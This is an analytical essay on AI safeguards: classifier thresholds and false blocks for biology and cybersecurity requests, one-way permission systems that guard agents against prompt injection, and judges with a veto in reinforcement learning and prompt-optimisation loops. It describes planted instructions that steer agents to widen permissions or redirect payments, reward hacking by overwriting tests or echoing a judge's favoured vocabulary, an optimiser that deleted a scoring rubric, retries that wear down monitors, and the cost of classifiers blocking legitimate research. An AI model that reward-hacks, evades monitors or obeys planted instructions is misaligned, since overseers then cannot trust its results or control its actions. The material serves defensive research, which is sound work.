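Anthropic published no miss rate for the revised classifier. It said only that it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both beneficial and harmful uses. This omission is serious because raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but with more misses. Anthropic described rewritten rules and new training data, which suggests that the new classifier is more accurate, but outsiders would need the old and new classifiers' miss rates on the same harmful requests to confirm it. Publishing those two rates would give attackers little help, and Anthropic had already released miss rates for the classifier in Claude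 Code's auto mode.

The September release raised a similar difficulty in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced that its newest safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere in the same announcement described the change as around 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Part of the fall came from a change of policy. In June, Anthropic had classed finding software vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its filters were meant to stop. In September, it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. A block that was correct under the June policy therefore became a false block in September, even if the classifier was no more accurate.

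### How wide should the margin be?

The main argument for a wide margin is that one miss might be catastrophic. Let C_m be the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false block. Blocking a request with probability p of being harmful is worthwhile when the expected damage prevented exceeds the expected cost of refusing an innocent person:

p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f, or p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a miss is a million times as bad as a false block, the operator should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. By that reasoning, blocking nearly all of biology could be sensible. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes.

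However, the answer depends on what the two costs include. C_m should count only the harm that the model's response adds to what the person could have done anyway. When several weaker models will perform the same task, as with the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, the added harm may be close to zero. A margin is easiest to defend around abilities that no other available model has, and becomes harder to defend as other models catch up.

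C_f is far larger for some people than for others. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, had sped up parts of the company's drug-design work about tenfold. In September, it reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets succeeded, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. These are the company's own measurements, but they indicate what it was withholding from most biologists. A classifier also can't always distinguish treatment from attack by subject matter. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom.

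Users who cannot predict when a model will refuse, or tell whether it is trying its best, may switch to a less guarded one, much as some users of coding tools turn off safeguards that interrupt them too often. A harmless user who switches to a weaker model gets somewhat worse results. If the other model is equally capable, an attacker can use it too, so the filter no longer denies them anything, and the original developer loses the chance to spot the misuse in its records. It is uncertain how many people leave. The loudest complaints in June came from AI researchers and developers, who can change suppliers more easily than most.

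Whether the Fable 5 launch was reasonable depends again on the baseline. The wide margin left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since they would have had no access then either, and it let everyone else start work. A good narrow filter would have served biologists much better, but Anthropic did not have one in June. That defence weakens with every month the margin stays in place. It also assumes that Anthropic could not have built a better classifier before launch, when it had commercial reasons to hurry. Goldman notes that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public.

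### Who can lift a block

A blocked user has several options, but none of them overrides the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a user can edit the message and try again, accept an answer from the weaker model, or turn off automatic switching so that a block pauses the conversation. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may be blocked because of text that someone else wrote. Returning to Fable can trigger another block if the original request is still in the conversation.

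Some false blocks cost users money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. A blocked request with 100,000 tokens of documents would cost about a dollar if charged at Fable 5.1's list price, which was $10 per million input tokens. The user also pays for the weaker model's answer, less a small credit. Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that these classifiers have its lowest false-positive rates. But most blocks can be false even when the false-positive rate is low, as the million-request example showed, so harmless customers may still be paying most of these charges.

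Users can report an incorrect block through a feedback button, which is the closest thing they have to an appeal. Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its safeguards later, but the original request stays blocked. A real appeal would send the case to a person who could release the answer. This would be slow and expensive at the scale of a chatbot, and the reviewer would need enough expertise to judge, for example, a question about protein design. Developers also need to check feedback before training on it, because an attacker can report a correct block as a mistake.

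Retraining helps many users at once, but as in August, the developer's staff still control whether restrictions are loosened. A retrained classifier may let through harmful requests that the old one caught, so its release needs the same scrutiny as any other loosening of restrictions.

Vetted access leaves the public filter unchanged and gives selected people a less restricted version. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its weapons classifiers after staff examined their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. Anthropic now runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* directs teams to them if the safeguards interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction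 for some researchers", and it too offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have contracts with it.

Vetting lowers the base rate of harmful requests. If the rate fell from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the classifier from the earlier example would make more than 5,000 false blocks for every correct one, so removing it for this group would reduce protection only slightly on average. But a rare harmful member, or anyone who stole a member's password, would have an unfiltered model, and the member would probably also have the training to use it.

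The benefits also go first to people at established institutions. A student, an independent researcher or a small foreign laboratory may be just as harmless but find it harder to prove. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to gain access within weeks. In September, it announced the first participants in the life-sciences programme, developed with the US government, and at that point only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Researchers outside such programmes may face similar restrictions on other models. Claude Opus 5.5 now has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it is more capable than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

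According to the same help page, Anthropic is also trying to reduce false blocks partly by considering "a range of account trust signals", which it does not list. These might include an account's age or payment history. Such signals could help users whom no institution will vouch for, and they don't require an application form. But if a model calculates the trust score, and a high score lets through a request that the filter would otherwise have stopped, the model is a learned approver. Attackers can exploit that by buying old accounts or behaving well for a few months.

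An operator can use trust signals without breaking the one-way rule if people grant leniency and software may only withdraw it. For example, a laboratory that passes a manual check might start with a blocking threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5. If somebody then logs in from an unfamiliar country, the software can lower the threshold back to 0.5, but only a staff member can raise it again.

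## Permissions that a model may shrink but not widen

Trust signals of this kind let software move a laboratory's blocking threshold in one direction. The same arrangement can govern a list of permissions. A learned component rewrites the rules that a deterministic check will apply to every later action, rather than judging each action itself. It may remove permissions on its own, but someone else has to agree before it adds any.

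Letting a model shrink permissions but not widen them suits agents because nobody can write a good rule list for every task in advance. An agent needs the payment tool to pay a bill but not to arrange a meeting. If one fixed policy covers both tasks, an attacker who plants an instruction in a meeting invitation may be able to make the agent move money.

### How Progent changes a policy

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions first posted Progent, the permission system mentioned earlier, in April 2025 and have since revised it. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then drafts a policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum payment or a list of recipients. Ordinary code checks every call the agent makes against these rules, starting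 with the forbidding ones, and blocks any call that no rule matches. When a call is blocked, the agent by default gets an error message with the reason and continues working.

After each call, Progent considers a policy update in two stages. A model first sees the request, the tools and that call, and decides whether the result could matter to the policy. It doesn't see the result, so text planted there cannot persuade it that an update is necessary. If it answers yes, a model reads the result too and drafts a new policy. An attacker can influence this draft, so a solver compares it with the current policy before it takes effect.

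A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that none exist. A policy P allows tool t with arguments v when no forbidding rule matches and at least one allowing rule does. Write this condition as φ_P(t, v). For a proposed policy P′, the solver looks for a call that satisfies

φ_P′(t, v) ∧ ¬φ_P(t, v),

which is a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If there is none, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so the update is a tightening as defined earlier. Progent's developers call this a narrowing, and the system applies it at once. They call every other update an expansion, and it needs approval.

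Suppose the current policy allows mail to anyone at a client's company, and the draft allows mail only to Alice, who works there. The solver finds no call that the draft would newly allow, so the draft takes effect. If the draft instead allows mail to Alice and an outside accountant, the solver finds that mail to the accountant would be newly allowed. Neither policy contains the other, but the test treats the draft as an expansion, so the whole draft waits for approval. If the approver refuses it, the agent can still email everyone at the company, including the people the draft would have cut off.

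Between approvals, the allowed sets can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

The developers call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker controls every draft, provided that the solver is correct and the system never treats a failure to reach an answer as proof that a change narrows the policy. Yin, who grades defences by the source of their guarantees, classes Progent's check on individual calls as deterministic rules but its monotonic confinement as backed by a theorem. The theorem covers changes to the policy but not the first draft, P₀, which a language model wrote, so an overly broad P₀ can stay broad for the whole task.

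### Two expansions that look alike to the solver

The developers follow an agent with access to email and Slack, a workplace messaging service, through five steps. Its first policy, P₁, is too narrow for the task, so the updating model proposes P₂, which adds new tools. The solver finds calls that P₂ allows and P₁ blocks, so the update waits for approval. After that approval, the next update, P₃, limits Slack messages to a recipient called alice. Because this narrows the policy, it applies immediately. At the fourth step the agent tries to send an email, and the policy blocks it. The error message steers the agent back to the user's task, which it finishes at the fifth step.

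Now suppose the agent had read a message containing a line from one of the developers' attacks, a reminder to update the policy and permit the necessary tools. The updating model might draft a policy that allows email to the attacker's address. The solver would find the new call and hold the draft for approval, as it did with P₂. It cannot distinguish this draft, which serves the attacker, from P₂, which serves the user, because both add calls. The formal test ensures that someone has to decide, but the quality of the decision depends entirely on the approver.

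### Results with every expansion approved

The developers tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent. The developers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because a policy that permits booking a hotel cannot stop them.

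In both of these runs, the approver accepted every expansion automatically. The developers intended this to represent a careless user, and it is a sensible worst case. But because every draft took effect, whether it narrowed or widened the policy, the updating model was a learned approver, and the headline results do not test the one-way property.

A separate AgentDojo experiment compared four ways of handling updates.

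| Approver setting | Attack success | Effect on the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| No updates after the first policy | 2.5% | Agent cannot adapt to what it learns |
| Apply narrowings, refuse expansions | slightly under 1.0% | Agent cannot gain a tool it turns out to need |
| Apply everything | 1.0% | More tasks completed than with no updates |
| Person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% | Someone has to do the reviewing |

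Attack success fell by 38.9 percentage points in the headline run, and the first policy accounts for 37.4 of them. The model wrote that policy before the agent had read anything an attacker could have planted. Updates removed most of the remaining attack success, even when the system approved every expansion, because narrowings also took effect. The best test of monotonic confinement is to compare refusing expansions with accepting them, and on AgentDojo the results differed by less than one percentage point. The 0% for human review assumes a reviewer who would never grant unrestricted use of the payment tool and would spot a malicious address in a list of recipients.

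These benchmarks offer few occasions to expand the policy. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that ASB tasks take a single step, and that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. That may be why the developers found that only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

Even a 6% expansion rate can mean frequent interruptions, since a task may involve many updates. If each of ten updates had an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, 46% of tasks would need approval at least once. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested Progent on AgentDojo with four other models and counted between 1.06 and 1.62 approval requests per attacked run.

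### Needs that appear during the task

A system that could only shrink permissions would have to start with every permission the task might require. That works when the request names each action, but many requests don't. In an example from *Trident*, a user's manager has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event, with an invoice and a few requests. The user tells the agent to do what the email asks and pay from the team account. Before reading the email, nobody can say which supplier the agent should pay or whom it should write to. An initial policy that allowed for every possibility would also allow most of what an attacker might want, and a narrower one might not let the agent finish the task.

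Wrongly removing a permission also has lasting effects. If a model removes a tool the agent needs, every later step has to do without it, whereas a classifier that wrongly blocks one message makes a new decision on the next. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of removing something the agent will still need, and nobody restores it. Then 27% of tasks will have lost a necessary permission after three updates, and 52% after seven.

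Li and colleagues saw this kind of accumulation when they tested Progent on 60 longer tasks, which averaged about seven steps and 33 available tools. Every task required replanning and included at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent completed 32 of the 60 tasks and the agent with Progent completed 4. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 31 and 15. Progent's policies became inaccurate when many tools were available, and over a long task the errors built up until the policies blocked almost every useful action. The success rate of attacks on the GPT-4o agent fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but this drop may partly reflect how little the agent could still do.

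Other one-way designs have the same difficulty, including systems that label each piece of untrusted data and restrict whatever depends on it. In an ordinary program, the effect of reading a label can end when the relevant branch ends. But an agent plans again after every observation, so each new decision inherits all the labels so far, and the permitted actions dwindle within a few steps. Security researchers call this label creep. The CaMeL system avoids much of this problem by writing its whole plan before reading any untrusted data, so it cannot handle tasks in which the data determines the plan. In the tests reported in *Trident*, CaMeL let no attack through but completed only 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1.

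Allowing expansions restores some usefulness but also lets some attacks succeed again. In 43 of the 45 tasks used in the same tests, the agent had to take part of its plan from the content that carried the attack. When every update was approved, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 12.9% to 68.1% with no defence. Progent's developers had earlier tested three attacks on the updating process in AgentDojo, which barely raised the attack success rate even with automatic approval. The results most likely differ because an attacker's request stands out when the user has asked for something specific, but looks like part of the task when the user has asked the agent to do whatever the email says.

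A careful approver would have stopped many of these attacks, but between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks on Progent still succeeded when the testers assumed a person who rejects any request that names the attacker's target, such as a bank account. In those runs, no request had shown the attacker's call beforehand. This can happen when the first policy already allows the call, or when somebody approves a general rule that covers it, such as "allow payments for this task", which includes payments the agent hasn't proposed yet.

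### Fixed layers above the model's policy

One way to limit bad expansions is to add a policy that no model can edit and that ranks above the model's own policy. Progent supports this with "generic policies", which an organisation, a developer or a user writes by hand. Code checks the policies in order of priority and applies the first one that expressly allows or forbids the call.

This makes prohibitions at the top secure, but it is looser than it may appear. Let E be the calls that the generic policy expressly allows, F the calls it expressly forbids, and P the model's task policy. The system as a whole allows

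E ∪ (A(P) \ F).

In Progent, the model's policy cannot permit calls that the generic policy forbids. It also cannot block calls that the generic policy expressly allows, but it can permit calls that the generic policy never mentions. Progent's developers describe the combined allowed set as lying within the generic policy's allowed set, which is true only if the generic policy is taken to allow everything it doesn't expressly forbid. In their AgentDojo tests, the generic policy allowed read-only tools and forbade nothing, so the limits on payments and outgoing mail came entirely from the model's drafts. An organisation that wants Progent to limit what the model can permit has to list the prohibited calls in the generic policy.

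Claude Code shows the same difference between priority and restriction. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, an organisation's settings override those of individual developers and projects, except for a few security-sensitive settings where a stricter value from a lower level still applies. Without these exceptions, an organisation's permissive setting would override a developer's stricter one.

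In *Trident*, by contrast, an ordinary call has to pass every layer. An administrator writes a root policy for all tasks, and a model narrows it to a ceiling for the current task and writes a smaller starting policy within that. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, a checker verifies that

A(P₀) ⊆ A(P_ceiling) ⊆ A(P_root).

The model that writes these policies receives only trusted material, such as the user's request and the tool definitions. It never receives emails or requests from the agent, so planted text cannot influence its rules, although it can influence Progent's updates.

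Templates make the rules flexible enough to handle the caterer's invoice. The administrator writes a rule that allows one payment of up to $5,000 and leaves the account blank, to be filled only from the company's own supplier records. The checker confirms at the start that the rule stays within the ceiling however the blank is filled. When the agent later looks up the caterer in those records, ordinary code fills in the account and activates the rule. If the email gives new bank details for the caterer, the payment fails, because an account number taken from an email cannot fill the blank. The attacker might still get the agent to pay the wrong supplier, but only one already in the records.

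Activating a template widens what the agent can do at that moment, so a test against the current policy would count it as an expansion. But it adds nothing to the set of calls that the checker approved at the start. With templates, expansions are therefore decided before the attacker has had any influence, but somebody has to foresee the kinds of permission a task might need.

The user can approve one exact call for a need that nobody foresaw, but the call must still satisfy the root policy. The system asks again if the agent repeats the call. The user can also request a new rule for the rest of the task, which must stay within the root policy too. In tests on the 45 tasks, the agent completed 54% to 74% of attacked runs, compared with 34% to 69% for Progent. Attacks succeeded in at most 4.8% of runs when the testers granted every request, and in none when they assumed the user rejected every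 request that showed the attacker's call. With GPT-4.1, the system cost 3.8 times as much to run as Progent.

The fixed top layer contributed fairly little to these results. When the testers replaced their hand-written root policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change, attack success with GPT-4.1 rose only from 4.1% to 5.8%, with every request granted. The root policy still limits the damage that one mistaken approval can do. It would matter more in a company where some actions, such as paying an unknown account, are never acceptable.

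The approach still works poorly when the choice of actions depends on the content. On the 18 tasks of this kind, the agent completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs. For a request such as "do what Jane's email says", no policy can always separate the user's wishes from an attacker's, because the user has let whoever wrote the text choose the actions.

### Authority that returns only with a new task

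Under a stricter design, nobody can widen a task's permissions once the task has begun. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* (2026) describes such a design for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Each run of an agent begins with a ceiling on its permissions, which is the intersection of an approved template for that kind of task, the authority of the person or system that started it, and the data owners' policies. The agent's credentials expire when the task ends.

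During the task, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes permissions when certain events occur, such as the agent reading protected data. The policy lists these events and their consequences in advance, so an operator can inspect and test each step. Progent instead uses a model to choose what to remove. With the Trust Ratchet, the agent receives the protected data only after every enforcement point has confirmed that it is applying the new restrictions.

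Silverlock gives the example of an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers each night and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, it may fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post the summary. When the report arrives, and before the agent can read it, the ratchet removes the permissions to fetch reports and open support cases. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to comply, but it can no longer open one. It can still post its summary, which has a fixed format with no space for free text.

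The example also shows a drawback of the ratchet. If the report is missing a page, the agent cannot fetch it again, and no one can reopen the route for the current run. Someone has to authorise a new task, which runs in a separate environment with its own ceiling. An attacker might try to escape the restrictions by getting the agent to copy protected data into the new task's instructions. To prevent this, the data keeps its classification, and the new task starts with the corresponding restrictions unless an authorised step lowers the classification. Inputs of unknown origin also put a task in the restricted state or stop it from starting.

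Removing permissions when specified events occur, rather than when a model judges it necessary, makes errors more predictable but not necessarily rarer. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet policy will block harmless work along with attacks, especially while the categories of data are coarse. No trials of the design have been published, so it is unknown how many tasks would have to restart. The design also doesn't handle agents that serve several people with different permissions, which Silverlock describes as an unsolved problem.

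Templates can gain or lose permissions between tasks. Software compares each template with records of past runs and proposes removing unused permissions or adding ones whose absence seems to have caused failures. A policy owner decides, and any change applies only to future tasks. How often a permission is requested or used is a poor guide to whether a template should include it, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an agent may need a permission that has gone unused for months to recover from a rare fault.

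## Judges with a veto in training and self-improvement loops

An attacker who repeats a forbidden request might make a few dozen attempts, but a model in training makes many thousands. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each problem, and a program or a judge gives each answer a score called the reward. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Self-improvement loops rewrite the model's instructions without changing the model itself, and keep whichever version scores best. Both methods select for whatever the judge approves, so its mistakes matter more than they would in a single check.

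### Why errors do not average out

Suppose a judge grades essays out of 100, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. If it grades 1,000 essays that all deserve 70, the average grade will be very close to 70 because the errors mostly cancel out. But an optimiser that keeps only the essay with the highest grade will select the one the judge overrated most. That essay's grade will be about 86, although it is no better than the others.

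A judge's errors do limited damage if they follow no pattern, because one essay passing by luck doesn't help the next one pass. Real judges tend to err in consistent ways, which a model in training can learn. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests grading its code. Researchers call exploiting such a flaw reward hacking. The model lost reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer, but most runs ended in hacking anyway, whether the monitor was a language-model judge or a probe.

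The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly reversing 10% or 30% of the correct labels. These simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The harm in the hacking results may therefore come mainly from errors a model can learn to cause. If so, those results are easier to reconcile with *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards.

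Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal such errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a model graded answers with help from fixed code. When the code was removed, accuracy on ordinary answers stayed at about 95%, but the share of adversarial answers wrongly given credit rose from 18.0% to 21.2%.

### How PROCTOR accepts a change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on self-improvement loops that ran for months on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In an early prototype, one language model rated code from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The second model once replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The first model then produced prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every quality. A flat 3 happened to be closer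 to the reference scores than the original 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92. The loop promoted the instructions without a rubric as its best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

The misleading score came from ordinary code, so a deterministic check is not necessarily safe to optimise against. The prototype's selection step also relied on the score alone.

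PROCTOR, the system Wahi now uses, divides the work among four roles so that no component both proposes a change and applies it. The Critic reads failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not write instructions. The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small patch. The Teacher grades the patch on whether it generalises, preserves the prompt's structure, is concise and can be carried out. These three are language models with no tools or file access, and they see only training cases. The Orchestrator, a coordinating agent, is the only component that can run tests, edit files or apply a patch.

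Let S be the current prompt, p a proposed patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the share of training cases the agent passes. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and new examples, search for added instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still parses and specifies the same output format. The Teacher can reject a patch that passed these checks but cannot overturn a mechanical rejection, so it holds a veto over changes to the prompt.

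The Teacher is needed because a mechanical check misses some faults. Suppose a patch adds a rule that limits how long contracts may run. The rule will hold for new contracts if the limit comes from a professional standard, but an identically worded rule may be worthless beyond the test cases if the Optimizer inferred the limit from three failures.

Running the mechanical checks first also saves money. In one run on 100 cases, the exchange among the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the agent used about 45 million.

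### Thirteen rejections in about fifty iterations

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions over roughly fifty iterations on ten test suites.

| What happened | Count |
|---|---|
| Performance fell after the change, so the loop reversed it | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
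| The agent passed a test designed to be impossible | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six changes that lowered performance. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those figures fit a nine-case suite that Wahi lists with the same starting rate. If that is the suite, the agent went from eight passes to three. The Teacher judges the text of a patch, which is often a poor guide to how the patched agent will behave.

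The total of 13 probably overstates what the gates achieved. It includes the deleted rubric, which the prototype had promoted and a person caught. The two patches with too many examples arose because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples, while the mechanical check allowed one. The table also leaves out patches that the Teacher rejected, so it provides no evidence of how much the learned veto contributed.

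The final performance test also has a weakness, because on some suites a language model decides whether the agent's output passes. Wahi describes an optimiser that found which vocabulary a judge rewarded and made the agent use it in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. A patch like this would satisfy R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S), so the Teacher would be the main safeguard against it. Wrong reference labels cause a similar problem. In another case, a data error had marked an unlawful contract as compliant, and the loop deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to match the wrong label.

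The evidence comes from suites of 9 to 100 cases, most with fewer than 20, and each measurement was run once. All the models belonged to one family, and outsiders cannot reproduce the figures because the system is not public. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimiser to a companion paper. The design is persuasive mainly because of the failures it responds to, but there is too little evidence to establish how often its gates prevent them.

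### Rewards a judge can only reduce

In reinforcement learning, the reward formula plays the role of PROCTOR's ordering rule. Let c be 1 if an answer passes a verifiable check, such as a set of software tests, and 0 if it fails. Let j be a learned judge's score between 0 and 1. Multiplying them gives a reward of c × j, which can never exceed c, so the judge can reduce or cancel a reward but cannot create one. If the reward is c + j instead, an answer that fails the check can still earn up to 1.

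Multiplying the judge's score by the test score, instead of adding them, can make honest work score higher than cheating. Suppose a model can tamper with the tests and always pass, or try honestly and pass 40% of the time. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and the judge gives tampered answers 0.05 and honest ones 0.5. Multiplying gives tampering 0.05 and honest work 0.20 on average. Adding gives tampering 1.05 and honest work 0.90 on average.

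In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested both formulas on arithmetic puzzles in which the learner could edit the file that graded it. Their judge was a discriminator, a model trained to tell the learner's answers from a set of demonstrations and retrained as the learner changed. With the check alone, the learner hacked more than 96% of the time, even under a standard penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. With the multiplied reward, hacking fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The added version did considerably worse, and hacked answers could still earn reward under it. On a second task, fixing bugs in code, the choice of formula made little difference.

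Hacking appeared briefly around step 30 with the multiplied reward, then declined. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise hacking once it became common. If so, part of the benefit came from retraining the judge, and a fixed judge with the same veto would not provide that part.

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a learned judge to score a model's reasoning about programming problems. A program that passed all its tests earned 1 point, plus up to 1 more for its reasoning. A program that failed earned neither. The judge adds reward, but it cannot lift a failing program above a passing one. Starting every correct program at 2 points and letting the judge deduct up to 1 would give the same rewards.

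When the researchers counted the reasoning score for every program, the score rose nearly to its maximum within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict gate. The model averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks with the strict gate and 54.9% when trained on test results alone.

Many tasks have no single test of correctness, so developers score answers against a list of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that if they average the criteria, a model can make up for a critical failure by meeting easier requirements. An answer that meets nine of ten equal criteria earns 0.9, even if the tenth was not to invent evidence. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the average by a second term that becomes zero if the answer breaks any rule against known forms of reward hacking. Meeting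 other criteria can then no longer offset a violation, but a language model checks those rules too, so the veto is only as reliable as that model.

Some designs apply the ordering rule only to serious violations. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trains a teaching agent whose reward is zero, without consulting the judge, if fixed code finds a critical violation. Otherwise the reward is 0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J, where T and P are code-checked scores for the agent's actions and their order, and J is the judge's score. A high J therefore cannot offset a critical violation, such as corrupting a student's records, but it can offset smaller faults. An agent with 0.6 on both code-checked scores and a perfect J earns 0.72, more than the 0.70 for an agent with perfect code-checked scores and a J of zero.

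### The case for letting a judge add reward

The main objection to a veto-only judge is that it can only reduce rewards, so it cannot correct the error when a fixed check rejects a good answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that common rule-based checkers for mathematics recognised only 86% of correct answers on average. They often rejected correct answers written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The checkers' errors became more common as the graded models improved.

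Huang and colleagues consulted a language model only when the rules rejected an answer, and let it overturn the rejection. This learned approver raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned a judge to be more accurate, and it recognised more correct answers in tests before it was used in training. After about 450 rounds of training with this judge, however, the learner began producing meaningless outputs that the judge accepted. Rewards surged while true accuracy fell, and even the best version from that run scored only 55.6%.

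Judges that can add reward are not always exploited. A different judge, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of exploitation in the same kind of training. But the more accurate of two judges can be the easier one to exploit, so a developer who lets a judge add reward has to compare its verdicts with an independent standard throughout training.

A veto-only judge is also useless when every answer fails, because there is no reward to reduce. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail about 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) relies on the verifier alone when some attempts pass and others fail, and uses a learned judge's score of the reasoning steps only when all attempts fail. The judge can never contradict a distinction the verifier has made, but it has complete control over what the model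 learns from the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues report average accuracy gains of about 20% and 12% for their smaller and larger models.

### What a model learns from being vetoed

Allowing a judge only to lower rewards caps the reward, but it doesn't limit what the model learns to do. Many training methods compare several answers to the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model writes four answers that all pass by tampering with the tests, and a judge catches two of them. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so training reinforces the two the judge missed, and the model learns which kind of tampering goes unnoticed. Without the judge, all four would have earned 1, and the comparison would have reinforced none of them.

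Whether a model learns to hack depends partly on how often the judge catches it. In the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, a hacked answer earned 3.5 points, minus a 3-point penalty if the monitor flagged it. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, a hack would earn 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned about 1.25 points on average, including penalties for those flagged by mistake. On those figures, hacking earns more than honest attempts once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of hacks.

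Replacing the judge may not restore accuracy. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by between 30% and 34%. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all had looked similar before training.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. At the most severe setting for probes, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. But in *RLVP* (2026), a rule-based penalty cut an agent's destructive actions to a sixth of the previous level, while the agent issued more productive commands than before. *RLVP* pairs each penalty with credit for the compliant action, so the agent does better by complying than by doing nothing.

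### How retries wear down a veto

Self-improvement loops and agents usually get another attempt after a rejection. If a judge misses a share m of bad proposals and every attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for overeager actions in Claude Code's auto mode. At that rate, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43% with three attempts and 84% with ten.

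Independence is unrealistic, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same proposal, resubmitting a rejected proposal unchanged will not get it through. Some proposals are also much easier to catch than others. If half of them have a 4% chance of getting through on each attempt and the other half have a 30% chance, the average is still 17%, but the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is only 39%. A proposer that learns from each rejection succeeds more often than it would if its attempts were independent. The last row below assumes that its chances rise from 17% to 30% and then 45%.

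| How attempts are related | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Same proposal, same verdict | 17% | 17% |
| Some proposals easier to catch than others | 17% | 39% |
| Independent attempts | 17% | 43% |
| Proposer improves after each rejection | 17% | 68% |

Wahi acknowledges this problem in PROCTOR. When the Teacher rejects a patch, the Optimizer gets the objections and may try again, up to three attempts in total. It retains the objections between attempts, which helps it fix real faults but also shows it what this Teacher will accept. A patch that passes on the third attempt may therefore be a real improvement, or it may only be more likely to get this Teacher's approval.

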